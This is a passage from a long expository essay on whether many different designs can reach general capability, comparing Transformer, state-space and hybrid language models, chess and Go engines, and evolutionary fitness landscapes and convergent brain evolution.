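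Actual memories are much larger than that. Mamba's 13.4 MiB is about 112 million bits, enough in principle for 5.6 million such facts, so this limit can't explain why a Mamba model fails with 16. What a model learns to store matters more at this scale. In the researchers' own small experiments, networks stored only about 0.39 bits in each number of their memory, although a 16-bit number could hold 16. Trained models seem to fail far below the proven limit, so better training might close part of the retrieval gap without any change of design.

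The conditional claim concerns tasks that need many steps in order. One example is tracking five cups in a row through a long list of instructions for rearranging them. The position of each cup depends on every instruction so far, and a Transformer with eight layers has only eight stages to work it out, however long the list is. Most complexity theorists believe that circuits of fixed depth can't solve this problem for lists of every length, but nobody had proved it when Chen and colleagues wrote. The same limit would apply to simple state-space models.

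Their experiments fit the theory. They trained networks on lists of up to 40 instructions and tested them on longer ones. When each instruction swapped two cups, an eight-layer Transformer was perfect at the lengths it had trained on but only 3% correct at 64 instructions. The LSTM was perfect at every length, up to 512. It easily beats the Transformer at this task, though it fell steadily further behind in predicting text. The LSTM's memory is still fixed, and the proved limit on storing facts applies to it too.

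One retrieval experiment trained very small networks to remember 128 facts of 8 bits each. A network whose memory held 64 numbers got 99.4% of the answers wrong, about the same as guessing. Adding one layer of attention over the whole text reduced the error to 6%, and doubling the training reduced it to 0.0%, which gives the headline result of 99.4% against 0.0%. Attention over only a short window didn't help. However, the full-attention layer adds a large memory, so the networks being compared didn't have equal memory. An attention-only network should also have managed the task, but it failed to train properly and got 91% wrong. The experiment therefore shows that a searchable record helps a network with a small fixed memory, but not that such a hybrid is better than a well-trained Transformer.

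Another experiment combined the two jobs by having each network follow a series of swaps and then look up the fact stored under the final arrangement. The hybrid succeeded in all three training runs at the length and number of facts the researchers had chosen in advance. No other design succeeded reliably, but one run of a network with only a running memory got 99.5% right. So at this size, the hybrid learns the task more reliably, but it isn't the only design that can learn it.

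The attention and memory parts of successful hybrids represented text less similarly than those of unsuccessful ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Measured by shared neighbours, the similarity was 0.58 before training, 0.38 in trained hybrids that failed and 0.28 in those that succeeded. The two parts had specialised, so even within a single network greater similarity went with less ability.

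### Ways round the limits

A model can work around the limit on steps by writing down its reasoning. If it writes out the new order of the cups after each instruction and reads that back, every line adds another pass through all its layers, so the number of steps can grow with the problem. Tools can work around the limit on memory, since a model that can search a document or save notes to a file doesn't have to hold every fact itself.

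Chen and colleagues accept both points and call this the strongest alternative to their account. They reply that long reasoning and tool calls take time and computing power, and that a file of notes is a searchable record, so the model still needs such a record, but outside the network. They also cite a study by Rawat and colleagues in which hybrids had no consistent advantage once the models could write out their reasoning.

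AI systems in everyday use already have both. So the proved limits apply to a bare network under a fixed budget and don't imply that systems built on Transformers or state-space models must fall short of general capability. A capable system that needs exact records and long chains of steps can get each from more than one kind of component.

### Which developers adopted hybrids

Many developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, now combine the two kinds of memory. Chen and colleagues collected 140 architectures released between July 2023 and May 2026 and counted 61 as hybrids, in which only some layers attend to the whole text. In the median hybrid, that was one layer in six. These are some of the hybrids released in 2025 and 2026, with a full-attention model for comparison:

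| Model | Developer | Layers with full attention | Memory for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | All | 305 GiB |
| MiniMax-01 | MiniMax | 1 in 8 | 38 GiB |
| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba | 1 in 4 | 23 GiB |
| Granite 4.0 H-Small | IBM | 1 in 10 | 15 GiB |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | About 1 in 4 | 23 GiB |

Hybrids are no longer confined to small experiments. Kimi K3, a hybrid released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and can process a million tokens at once. Nvidia's Nemotron-H and Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS are also hybrids.

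Developers have moved both away from full attention and back to it. MiniMax returned to it with its M2 model in October 2025. DeepSeek-V3 kept attention in every layer but compressed what each layer stores, so a million tokens take up about 65 GiB.

Saving memory could explain most of the spread of hybrids, even if they are no more capable. Chen and colleagues concede that efficiency alone could account for it. On RULER, a test of retrieval from long texts, hybrids with published results scored between 84 and 95, while Qwen3-32B, which uses full attention, averaged 93.7. A 7-billion-weight xLSTM scored about 20, although xLSTM models had matched Transformers on loss. But Bae and colleagues report that their hybrids, in models with up to 3 billion weights, beat pure designs by up to 2.9% in average accuracy on tests that included a few worked examples.

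Hybrids aren't a fully separate route from the Transformer, because they still depend on their attention layers. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, switching off the attention layers of existing hybrids reduced their retrieval to zero.

### How independent the laboratories are

Similar models from different organisations are often not separate evidence, because the organisations copied the same things. Ten of the 61 hybrids in the collection were converted from existing models by distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another's outputs. Much of their capability therefore came from the old design, even if some of their parts are new. In one series converted from Llama 3 8B, the version that kept half of the original attention layers scored 55.7% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the version that kept none scored 45.2%. The original model scored about 68%.

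Laboratories also reuse their own designs. Kimi K3 repeats the layer pattern of Moonshot's earlier Kimi Linear at 58 times the size. Huh and colleagues add two influences that act across the field. Researchers often aim for human-like performance, and designs that suit the available chips have an advantage. Either influence could make models converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

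Shared text is probably the largest common influence on language models. Pythia, Mamba and RWKV were trained on the same collection, which made them easier to compare but less independent. Koepke and colleagues say that overlapping internet data would lead us to expect broad agreement between vision and language models. Architecture matters too. In a small comparison, *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that the type of architecture predicted similarity in the middle layers better than the company or the training data did when similarity was measured by CKA, but the nearest-neighbour measure gave no clear answer. Training several architectures on collections of text with no documents in common could separate these influences, though the documents would still describe the same world.

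Wrong answers are a better test of independence than right ones, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. If three models each fail 10% of questions, all three will fail together on 0.1% of questions if their failures are independent, and on 10% if they share every failure. Some overlap is inevitable because some questions are hard for every model or have faulty answer keys. But if models from two laboratories give the same wrong answer as often as two training runs of a single recipe do, they should count as one success rather than two.

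Scores on different tests also tend to rise and fall together. Statisticians call this a general factor, meaning that one number for each model predicts much of its performance on every test. The results that Gabriel and colleagues report for their small models give a simple illustration:

| Task | Qwen | SmolLM2 | Mamba | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 100% | 100% | 92% | 46% |
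| Questions of mixed difficulty | 98% | 100% | 75% | 44% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 77% | 73% | 40% | 37% |
| Recalling paired items | 100% | 96% | 46% | 54% |

The fifth model, OLMo, scored zero on everything, apparently because of a fault in that version. Across the other four, the correlations between tasks range from 0.60 to 0.98, and a single score per model accounts for about 87% of the variation. With so few models and only a few dozen questions per task, these numbers are only illustrative.

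A general factor would appear if every good model shared one essential ingredient, or if the ingredients were unrelated but better-funded laboratories used more of all of them. A general factor therefore isn't evidence for one route to general capability over many. The exceptions are more informative. Mamba beats Pythia on three of the four tasks but loses on recall, the one task where the researchers had expected its fixed-size memory to be a handicap.

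If hybrids and Transformers rely on the same attention layers for long-range retrieval, dozens of successful models provide little more evidence than one would that different designs can reach general capability. A model without attention over the whole text would be much stronger evidence if it matched the others on both retrieval and loss. No such model in the collection had a high published score on long-range retrieval.

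## Chess and Go programs

Games have winners, so it is easier to tell whether a chess or Go program has passed a fixed level than whether a language model can reason. The obvious level to use is the best human player's. At least three different designs have passed it in chess, and a fourth plays at grandmaster strength. In Go, only one kind of design is known to have passed it.

### Searching with a hand-written evaluation

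A chess program searches through possible moves and the replies to them, and it evaluates positions by estimating who stands better without looking further ahead. It needs both search and evaluation because no computer can follow every line of play to the end of the game (Klein, *Neural Networks for Chess*, 2022).

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored chess positions using a function that people had written by hand. So did the open-source program Stockfish until 2020. Such a function takes features of a position, such as which pieces each side has, how safe the kings are and where the pawns stand. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If an extra knight counts for 3 and an exposed king for −0.5, a side with both gets 2.5.

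To choose a move, the program assumes that each side will play whatever is best for itself. Suppose White has two possible moves. Black's replies to the first move lead to positions that score 3, 5 and 6 for White. Black would choose the reply that scores 3, so the move is worth 3. The program then turns to White's second move and finds a reply that leads to a score of 2. That move can't be worth more than 2, so the program drops it without looking at Black's other replies.

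Programmers call this alpha-beta search. The shortcut never makes the chosen move worse, and it greatly reduces the number of positions the program has to evaluate. With 30 legal moves in every position, looking two moves ahead for each side produces 30⁴ = 810,000 final positions. If the program tried the best move first every time, it would need to evaluate only 1,799 of them. Much of the skill in writing such a program therefore lies in guessing which moves to try first. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that alpha-beta programs had been the strongest in chess for at least four decades, and that the Stockfish of that time examined about 70 million positions per second.

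### A network that learned from its own games

Silver and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, built a program called AlphaZero that knew nothing about chess except the rules. A large neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The network guides a different kind of search, Monte Carlo tree search:

1. Follow a line of play from the current position. At each step, prefer moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good estimates so far, and that the search hasn't tried often.
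2. On reaching a new position, get the network's estimate of the result.
3. Include that estimate in the average for every move along the line.
4. After many such lines, play the move that the search tried most often.

The network starts with random weights and learns from games that the program plays against itself. Let z be the result of a game, v the network's estimate of it, p the probability the network gave to each move, and π the share of the search that went to that move. Training reduces

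loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The network thus learns to predict who will win and which moves the search will prefer. A better network improves the search, and the better search provides better targets for the network. After nine hours and 44 million games, played on 5,000 specialised chips, AlphaZero met Stockfish in a 100-game match. It won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions per second, nearly 900 times fewer than Stockfish.

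Volunteers then built an open version, Leela Chess Zero, or Leela for short. Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, where a program that is d points ahead of another has an expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

*CCRL 40/40 Rating List* (2018) rated an early version of Leela at 2651 in May 2018, far below the leading programs. In February 2019, Leela lost a 100-game final to Stockfish by only ten wins to nine. If AlphaZero hadn't already shown what the design could do, people could easily have mistaken Leela's early weakness for the limit of the design.

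Before AlphaZero, there was little reason to expect this design to win. Silver and colleagues describe the record up to 2017, which fits in a small table:

| | Without a deep network | With a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta search | The strongest programs | Unable to compete |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Much weaker | AlphaZero |

Changing either half of the established design seemed to make a program weaker, but changing both made it stronger. In the three-switch device, 000 was a local maximum for a similar reason. The comparison is rough because nobody had swapped exactly one part of Stockfish. The earlier network programs were separate projects, and their quality varied widely. NeuroChess won 13% of its games against a standard program, while DeepChess reached the level of a strong grandmaster.

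### The combination that used to lose

Silver and colleagues had a plausible explanation for why networks and alpha-beta search didn't work well together. Monte Carlo tree search averages many of a network's estimates, so their errors tend to cancel, but alpha-beta search picks out the highest and lowest estimates, which often have the largest errors. Suppose ten positions are equal and the network's estimates are typically off by 0.1. The average of the ten estimates will typically be off by only 0.03, while the highest will be about 0.15 too high.

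Three years later, alpha-beta search with a neural network became the strongest design in chess. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* announced the change in August 2020. NNUE stands for an efficiently updatable neural network, which came from programs for shogi (Japanese chess). The network's first layer adds up a list of numbers for each piece on its square. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the list for the old square and adds the list for the new one, instead of recalculating the whole layer. The network is small enough to run on an ordinary processor. *Stockfish NNUE* explains that a graphics card wouldn't help, because sending it each position would take too long.

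In a test of 60,000 fast games, the version with the network scored 63% against the version with the hand-written evaluation, a gain of about 93 Elo points. The errors that worried Silver and colleagues evidently didn't rule out the combination. The main obstacle had been speed, and earlier attempts failed because their networks were slow or poorly trained. Yet anyone who surveyed every attempt in 2017 would reasonably have concluded that the combination was not worth pursuing.

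The design has also kept improving. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points on its predecessor, and Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 more.

### Choosing a move without searching

In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind dropped the search. They trained a Transformer with 270 million weights to read the position as a line of text and estimate how good each legal move is. The program plays the move with the highest estimate, without working out how the opponent might reply.

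Chess transformers still relied heavily on search, but it happened before the game rather than during it. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes the training data as containing about 528 million positions. Stockfish searched each legal move for 50 milliseconds, or about 1.5 seconds per position, which adds up to roughly 25 years of searching on a single machine.

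Mészáros and colleagues trained a similar model on these data and tested it on positions unlike any it had seen. On ordinary positions, its moves were always legal, and 56% of them were Stockfish's first choice. On strange boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% of its moves were legal but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. At Fischer Random chess, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order, the model was also weaker than programs that search. A program without search can't calculate its way through an unfamiliar position as an alpha-beta program can, so it depends on how well its training carries over.

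### Ratings and hardware

Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, give these ratings for the three newer designs. The first two are from 19 April 2026:

| Program | Design | Rating | Source of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Alpha-beta search, small network | 3652 | CCRL, games between programs |
| Leela | Tree search, large network | 3444 | CCRL, games between programs |
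| Ruoss and colleagues' model | Transformer, no search | 2895 | Blitz games on the website Lichess |

Subtracting 2895 from 3652 would be a mistake because Elo ratings depend only on results within one group of players. Adding 500 points to everyone in the group would change nothing. Lichess has a different group of players, mostly human, and its blitz games are much faster. Computer Chess Index (2026) lists one program at about 3500 in matches between programs and below 2900 on Lichess, and warns against comparing the two scales directly. Ratings differ even between CCRL's own lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) puts Stockfish 18 at 4093 for Fischer Random and at 3829 on a list for another set of shuffled starting positions.

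The gap between Stockfish and Leela also changes with the conditions. A difference of 208 points implies that Stockfish should score about 77% against Leela. But in the 2025 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), Season 28, Stockfish won by 57.5 to 42.5, which corresponds to 53 points. On the Fischer Random list, the two are 13 points apart, less than the margin of error. Leela has led some lists, including *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), from a Swedish group of testers.

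Stockfish and Leela are hard to compare fairly, largely because they need different hardware. Stockfish runs on ordinary processors, while Leela's large network needs a graphics card. CCRL adjusts thinking time by how fast an old version of Stockfish runs on the tester's processor, but that doesn't determine how fast Leela runs on a graphics card. The tester Stefan Pohl thought his processor was too fast for a fair match with his graphics card, so he gave Stockfish half as much time as Leela. In DeepMind's match, AlphaZero ran on four of the company's own specialised chips and Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads. Testers could equalise price, electricity or the number of calculations, but each choice might favour a different program. These results therefore can't show precisely how much more compute one design needs than the other, though they do show that both play far above the human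 level.

Leela may no longer be Stockfish's main rival. In the TCEC Season 29 final, which ended in April 2026, Stockfish beat a newcomer called Reckless 59 to 41, the chess news site Chessdom reported. Like Stockfish, Reckless combines alpha-beta search with a small network. Leela had finished third in the qualifying league, three points behind Reckless, although it reportedly scored 50% against Stockfish in that league (*TCEC S29 Superfinal*, 2026).

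### What Stockfish learned from Leela

The latest versions of Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero are not independent successes, because Stockfish's network learned chess largely from Leela. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (June 2021) announced that Stockfish had begun to use a network trained on Leela's data. The network in the next release, Stockfish 14, was trained on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions evaluated by Stockfish. The team behind Stockfish 17 called Leela's data "essential" for training its networks. For Stockfish 19, a Leela network rescored all of the hundreds of billions of training positions.

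But Stockfish was already ahead before any of this began. These are its results against Leela in four TCEC finals of 100 games each, calculated from the wins and draws that Chessdom lists:

| Final | Stockfish's evaluation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2020 | Hand-written | 53.5–46.5 |
| August–October 2020 | Small network, before Leela's data | 54.5–45.5 |
| December 2020–February 2021 | Small network, before Leela's data | 53–47 |
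| June–September 2025 | Small network, with Leela's data | 57.5–42.5 |

The 2020 results are better evidence than the 2026 ratings that many routes can lead to similar strength. That year, programs using a hand-written evaluation, a small network trained without Leela's data and a large self-taught network were close in strength, and all were far stronger than any person. Leela wasn't completely separate from Stockfish even then. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, a co-author of Stockfish started the project by adapting a Go program. But Leela's network learned from its own games, so its chess knowledge didn't come from Stockfish. Leela and AlphaZero should count as one design, because Leela's developers followed DeepMind's published method.

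Stockfish and Leela have since become less independent. They still search differently, but their evaluations of positions now have much in common. The searchless Transformer learned from Stockfish 16, which had itself learned from Leela's data. This shows that a very different architecture can learn what a search has found, but not that it could have discovered how to play strong chess by itself.

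### Why Go was different

Go has simpler rules than chess but was much harder for programs. Two players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A typical position has about 250 legal moves. Two moves by each side can lead to nearly 4 billion final positions, compared with 810,000 in the chess example. Even with perfect move ordering, alpha-beta search would have to evaluate about 125,000 of them.

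Evaluation was probably the bigger problem. A chess program can get a fair idea of who is winning by counting pieces. In Go, all stones are alike, and whether a group survives may depend on a fight dozens of moves away. Nobody managed to write rules that judged this well, and alpha-beta programs never got beyond a modest amateur level.

From 2006, Go programmers made much faster progress by doing without an evaluation function. From a given position, the program played many random games to the end and counted how often each side won. Tree search then directed more of these games towards promising moves. By 2013, the best such programs played as well as strong amateurs and could beat some professionals who gave them a head start of four stones, but progress had slowed.

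Playing more random games reduces the random error in the estimated chance of winning, but it doesn't correct bias. From an even position, the random error is typically 5 percentage points with 100 games and half a point with 10,000. If exactly one move in 200 saves a large group of stones, for example, a random player will nearly always miss it, and the average will be wrong however many games the program plays. A deep enough tree search would eventually find the move, so the method has no strict limit on how well it can play, but it was too slow to reach professional level on the computers of the time.

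In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. It kept the tree search used by earlier programs and added deep networks that suggested moves and judged positions. Its first networks learned from human games, but AlphaGo Zero learned without them in 2017. Silver and colleagues note that Go suits convolutional networks particularly well, because its rules are the same everywhere on the board and depend on which points are next to each other.

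Half of the design that later beat Stockfish, its Monte Carlo tree search, came from the stalled Go programs. Chess programmers had little reason to develop this method while alpha-beta search was working so well. Go programmers had no good alternative, so they improved it even though it looked inferior in chess. The small network that Stockfish adopted in 2020 came from shogi. In both cases, developers got past a local maximum in chess with an idea that had first worked in another game, where the same designs performed differently.

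No publicly known program has reached superhuman strength in Go without a deep network. The leading programs since 2016, such as KataGo, combine a network with tree search, though their networks and training differ. A network alone can be strong, but it is much weaker than one with search. DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, compared with 3,739 for the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol. Superhuman Go programs have also had exploitable weaknesses. In 2023, a human amateur repeatedly beat a top program with a strategy that another program had discovered.

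Chess has a way to judge positions that takes little computation and works tolerably well, so several designs could build on it. In Go, programs had to learn that judgement, and so far only deep networks have learned it well enough. This doesn't show that only one design can succeed in Go. Alpha-beta search with a neural network looked hopeless in chess until somebody built a fast enough network, and few people have had a reason to try equally hard in Go, where an excellent design already exists.

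### Why games are weak evidence

Deep Blue surpassed the best human chess player, yet nobody thinks that more computing power would have turned it into a scientist or a lawyer. Silver and colleagues point out that adapting such programs to other problems takes a great deal of human work. We therefore can't infer how many designs can reach general capability from the number that play superhuman chess.

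AlphaZero is more general, since nearly the same algorithm and settings worked for chess, shogi and Go. But it needed a separately trained network for each game, and it used the exact rules to work out the position after each move. It could also play tens of millions of complete games, each with an undisputed result. A company can't repeat a product launch millions of times to learn which plan works best, and its managers might disagree about whether a launch had succeeded.

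Clear results also make hill climbing unusually effective. Stockfish's 60,000-game test measured the gain from its new network to within about 2 Elo points, so developers can reliably keep improvements much too small to notice in ordinary play. Noisy scores created false local maxima in the catalogue of image classifiers, and scores for most human work are even noisier. Winning games is also the goal of a chess program, whereas a benchmark for office work or research measures only part of what people want.

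A program that is weaker at chess can still be more general. Dionisopoulos and colleagues cite an estimated rating of around 1700 for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 language model, when it only predicted the next move. That is the level of a decent club player. Stockfish would beat it easily, but the language model could also summarise a contract, translate a letter and write a short program.

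## Proteins and brains in evolution

Evolution has produced general capability at least once, in people. Natural selection works mostly by keeping improvements. Its landscape consists of genetic sequences, and two sequences are neighbours if a single mutation turns one into the other. Each sequence's score is its fitness, which is how well organisms with that sequence survive and reproduce.

When Sewall Wright introduced this landscape in 1932, he worried that selection would leave a species on the nearest peak, cut off from "innumerable other peaks" that were higher. Krug and Oros (2023), in *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes*, note that the statistician Ronald Fisher had taken the opposite view in a letter a year earlier, suggesting that true peaks should be rare because most candidates would be saddles. Researchers later made the same argument about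 network weights.

### The NK model

In the 1980s the biologist Stuart Kauffman and colleagues devised a model with an adjustable number of fitness peaks. A genome has N sites, each either 0 or 1. Each site's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of K other sites. The model assigns a random contribution to each combination of those K + 1 states, and a genome's fitness is the average of its sites' contributions.

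If K is 0, each site has a best state whatever the others are doing, so there is only one peak. If K is N − 1, a single mutation changes every contribution, and neighbouring genomes have unrelated scores. The expected number of peaks is then

2^N/(N + 1)

For N = 20 this gives 49,932, as it did for twenty switches with random scores.

For values of K in between, the number of peaks is easy to calculate if the sites form separate groups of K + 1 that affect only one another. A genome is a peak only if every group is at a peak, so the total number of peaks is the product of the numbers for each group. With K = 1, the twenty sites form ten pairs with an average of 4/3 peaks each, so the average total is (4/3)¹⁰, or about 18 peaks.

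| K, with N = 20 | Expected number of peaks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 18 |
| 3 | 336 |
| 9 | 8,666 |
| 19 | 49,932 |

The random case suggests that evolution should soon get stuck. If a genome scores higher than 99% of all genomes, the chance that none of its twenty neighbours scores higher is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. So it is probably a peak, even though more than 10,000 genomes are better. A large population can't easily leave such a peak, because selection removes harmful mutations before they spread.

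### Which orders of mutations work

Biologists call a path accessible if every mutation along it raises fitness. In 2006 Daniel Weinreich and colleagues looked for such paths in β-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from some antibiotics. Five mutations together make bacteria about 100,000 times as resistant to one drug, and they can occur in 120 different orders. The researchers tested all 32 combinations of the mutations and found that resistance rises at every step in only 18 of the orders.

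β-lactamase's 18 open orders are few compared with a perfectly smooth landscape, where all 120 would be open, but many compared with a random one. On a random landscape, if the starting enzyme were the worst variant and the final one the best, the four variants between them would come in rising order with probability 1/(4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 1/24, so about 5 orders would be open. *Predictability of evolutionary trajectories in fitness landscapes* (2011) also reports that scrambling its scores produces a landscape with many more peaks.

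Sometimes no direct path from one version of a protein to another steadily improves a given trait. Krug and Oros describe a study of 15 mutations in the spike protein that separate the Omicron variant of the coronavirus from the original strain. The mutations can occur in about 1.3 trillion orders, but no order improves the protein's binding at every step. The virus may have taken an indirect route, or selection may have favoured something other than binding, such as escape from antibodies.

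Even on a random landscape, detours can make an uphill path to the highest peak much more likely to exist. For very long sequences, a starting point as far as possible from the highest peak has an uphill path to it about 12% of the time if each site has two states. With four states, as in DNA, the figure is 49%. These paths may undo earlier mutations or pass through states that appear in neither the first sequence nor the last. A population may still miss such a path, because a different beneficial mutation can lead it to a lower peak.

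Having fewer peaks doesn't guarantee better access to the highest one. In the NK model with separate groups, an uphill path to the highest peak exists only if every group has an uphill path to its own highest point. If each of ten groups has such a path with probability 0.8, the chance that all ten do is about 11%. Krug and Oros report that for a fixed K above 0, uphill paths from the far side of the landscape become exponentially unlikely as N grows.

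### Measured landscapes

In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues tested nearly all 262,144 (4⁹) possible versions of a nine-letter stretch of DNA in one bacterial gene. The gene encodes an enzyme that *E. coli* needs and that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. The researchers grew bacteria carrying these variants together in the presence of the drug, then used sequencing to see which variants became more common.

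They found 514 peaks, compared with the roughly 644 that Krug and Oros calculate for a random landscape of that size. Most were low, but 74 were high, with at least a hundred times the natural enzyme's resistance to the drug. A typical high peak had uphill paths from 69% of the variants, while a typical low peak had them from only 28 variants in total. Of a million simulated climbs from random starting points, 76.5% ended on a high peak. The share was similar, 73.1%, when the researchers simulated whole populations with competing mutations.

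The 74 high peaks all have aspartic acid or glutamic acid, two chemically similar building blocks, at the same position in the enzyme. Most successful climbs began with a mutation to one of the two. The peaks can therefore be counted as 74 good solutions or as 74 versions of one. The versions aren't interchangeable, however, because only some of the mutations found among them also protect against a chemically modified form of the drug.

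The simulated climbs started within a connected region containing about half of all the variants. Nearly all the other variants, and all of their neighbours, fail to make a working enzyme, so selection would have nothing to favour there. The gene segment is also a tiny part of one genome. But *How far can you go?*, a review of protein landscapes, describes a separate study of the same enzyme by D'Costa and colleagues, who also found that the highest peak could be reached from most starting sequences.

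Other landscapes are harder to climb. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2024), in *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor*, studied a stretch of DNA where the protein TetR binds to switch genes off. They varied eight letters and measured how strongly each variant let TetR repress a gene. Of the 2,092 peaks, 58 were stronger than the natural sequence. One of those 58 could be reached by an uphill path from only one of the 15,673 variants that weren't peaks, and another from 8,231 (52.5%).

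Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026), in *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, did the same for CRP, Fis and IHF, proteins that each control many genes:

| Landscape | Variants analysed | Peaks | High peaks | Climbs that end on a high peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimethoprim resistance | 135,178 | 514 | 74 | 76.5% |
| TetR | 17,765 | 2,092 | 58 | 20% |
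| CRP | 31,975 | 2,154 | 61 | 10% |
| Fis | 43,222 | 2,312 | 172 | 15% |
| IHF | 41,325 | 2,453 | 199 | 13% |

In four of the five landscapes, most climbs end on a low peak. For CRP, Fis and IHF, the share of climbs that reach a high peak is still almost three times as large as with shuffled scores. That share rises to about 20% in simulated populations of only 100 individuals, where slightly harmful mutations can spread by chance and carry a population across a valley.

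The last column also depends on how high a peak has to be to count. For the three 2026 landscapes, a high peak is one that beats the natural sequence. If the strongest variant scores 1, the natural sequence scores 0.71 for CRP but 0.97 for Fis, so a population could fall just short of the Fis threshold and still regulate its genes very well. The binding studies measured how strongly a gene was regulated, not fitness, and the strongest regulation isn't always best for the organism.

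Missing data probably make the binding landscapes look more rugged than they are. Each TetR variant has 24 neighbours, but the researchers had reliable measurements for only about a third of them. On a complete random landscape, 4% of variants would be peaks. Because so many neighbours are missing, shuffling the TetR scores gives 15%, compared with 12% in the unshuffled data. Some of the apparent peaks therefore probably have a higher neighbour that wasn't measured. The trimethoprim study had far fewer gaps.

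Even an accurate count of peaks is little help in predicting how well a search will do. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) compared several kinds of model landscape and found that, in most of them, the number of peaks was only weakly related to how well climbers did.

### Neutral networks

Many mutations change a sequence without changing what it does. A neutral network is a set of sequences that have the same form or function and are connected by single mutations. It forms a plateau in the fitness landscape, and a population can drift across it without losing fitness until it reaches a sequence one mutation away from a fitter one.

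A neutral network is a peak only if it is fitter than every other form it borders. Srivastava and colleagues show that if fitness values are random, a network that borders n other forms has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being a peak, the same rule as for single designs. A network that borders two other forms is therefore a peak a third of the time, and one that borders 22 is a peak about 4% of the time. Peaks that border more forms tend to be higher. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average fitness is 0.75 if they border two forms and 0.96 if they border 22. Larger networks usually border more forms, so large low peaks are rare.

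In *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules*, Goldbach, Martin and Wagner (2026) tested how much this depends on the underlying chemistry. RNA is a chain of four kinds of base, and it folds when certain bases pair. The researchers predicted the folded shape of all 16.8 million chains of 12 bases under the natural pairing rule and nine alternatives. They then gave the shapes random fitness values and simulated climbs on 200 landscapes for each rule.

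Under the natural rule, an average of more than 80% of climbs reached the highest fitness. Under one alternative, the share ranged from 20% on some landscapes to over 90% on others. Under another, only 10% of climbs found the best shape when about 1% of chains folded into it, compared with 60% under the natural rule. That alternative's neutral networks bordered fewer other shapes, so more of them were local peaks. Plateaus therefore aren't enough by themselves, because they also need to border many different forms. These are predictions for very short chains, and real RNA molecules are often much longer.

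Neutral changes can also help in living cells. In an experiment that Li and colleagues describe, researchers let mutations with no effect on function build up in a yellow fluorescent protein in *E. coli*, then selected for green fluorescence. Populations with this hidden variation turned green faster, reached higher fitness, and evolved a wider range of solutions than populations without it.

### Does evolution repeat itself?

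When a landscape has many good peaks, we may be able to predict that a climb will reach one of them without being able to predict which one. In the trimethoprim simulations, 1,000 climbs from a single starting variant ended on about 30 different high peaks on average. The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Simon Conway Morris disagreed about how far this applies to the history of life.

Gould's argument that a replay of evolution would turn out differently came largely from the Burgess Shale, a fossil deposit about 500 million years old. Many of its animals had body plans unlike any alive today, and Gould saw no way to predict which would leave descendants. Conway Morris had studied the same fossils but reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Life's Solution* (2003). Similar features, such as the camera-like eyes of octopuses and vertebrates, have evolved many times, so Conway Morris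 argued that there are few good solutions and that evolution tends to find them. He considered something like human intelligence nearly inevitable once complex life has evolved.

Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with twelve *E. coli* populations, which began in 1988, gives some support to each view. All twelve came to grow faster on their usual sugar, by about 70% on average after 50,000 generations, and lost the ability to use another sugar, ribose. Growth rate was therefore highly repeatable, but only one population evolved the ability to use citrate. The gains in growth rate slowed over time, though a curve with no upper limit fitted the data better than one with a ceiling.

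It isn't clear whether intelligence is more like growth rate or the use of citrate. If many small changes each add to it, as with growth rate, it should evolve repeatedly. If it needs a rare combination of earlier mutations, as the use of citrate did, it would be unsurprising for it to evolve only once. Most of Conway Morris's examples are also broad abilities, which are more likely to recur than the exact species whose survival Gould thought unpredictable.

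### Bird and mammal brains

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago and resembled a lizard. Crows can count and use tools, and ravens plan ahead. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, says that a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same" as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. Bird brains pack their neurons more tightly, so the two brains differ less in neuron count than in weight.

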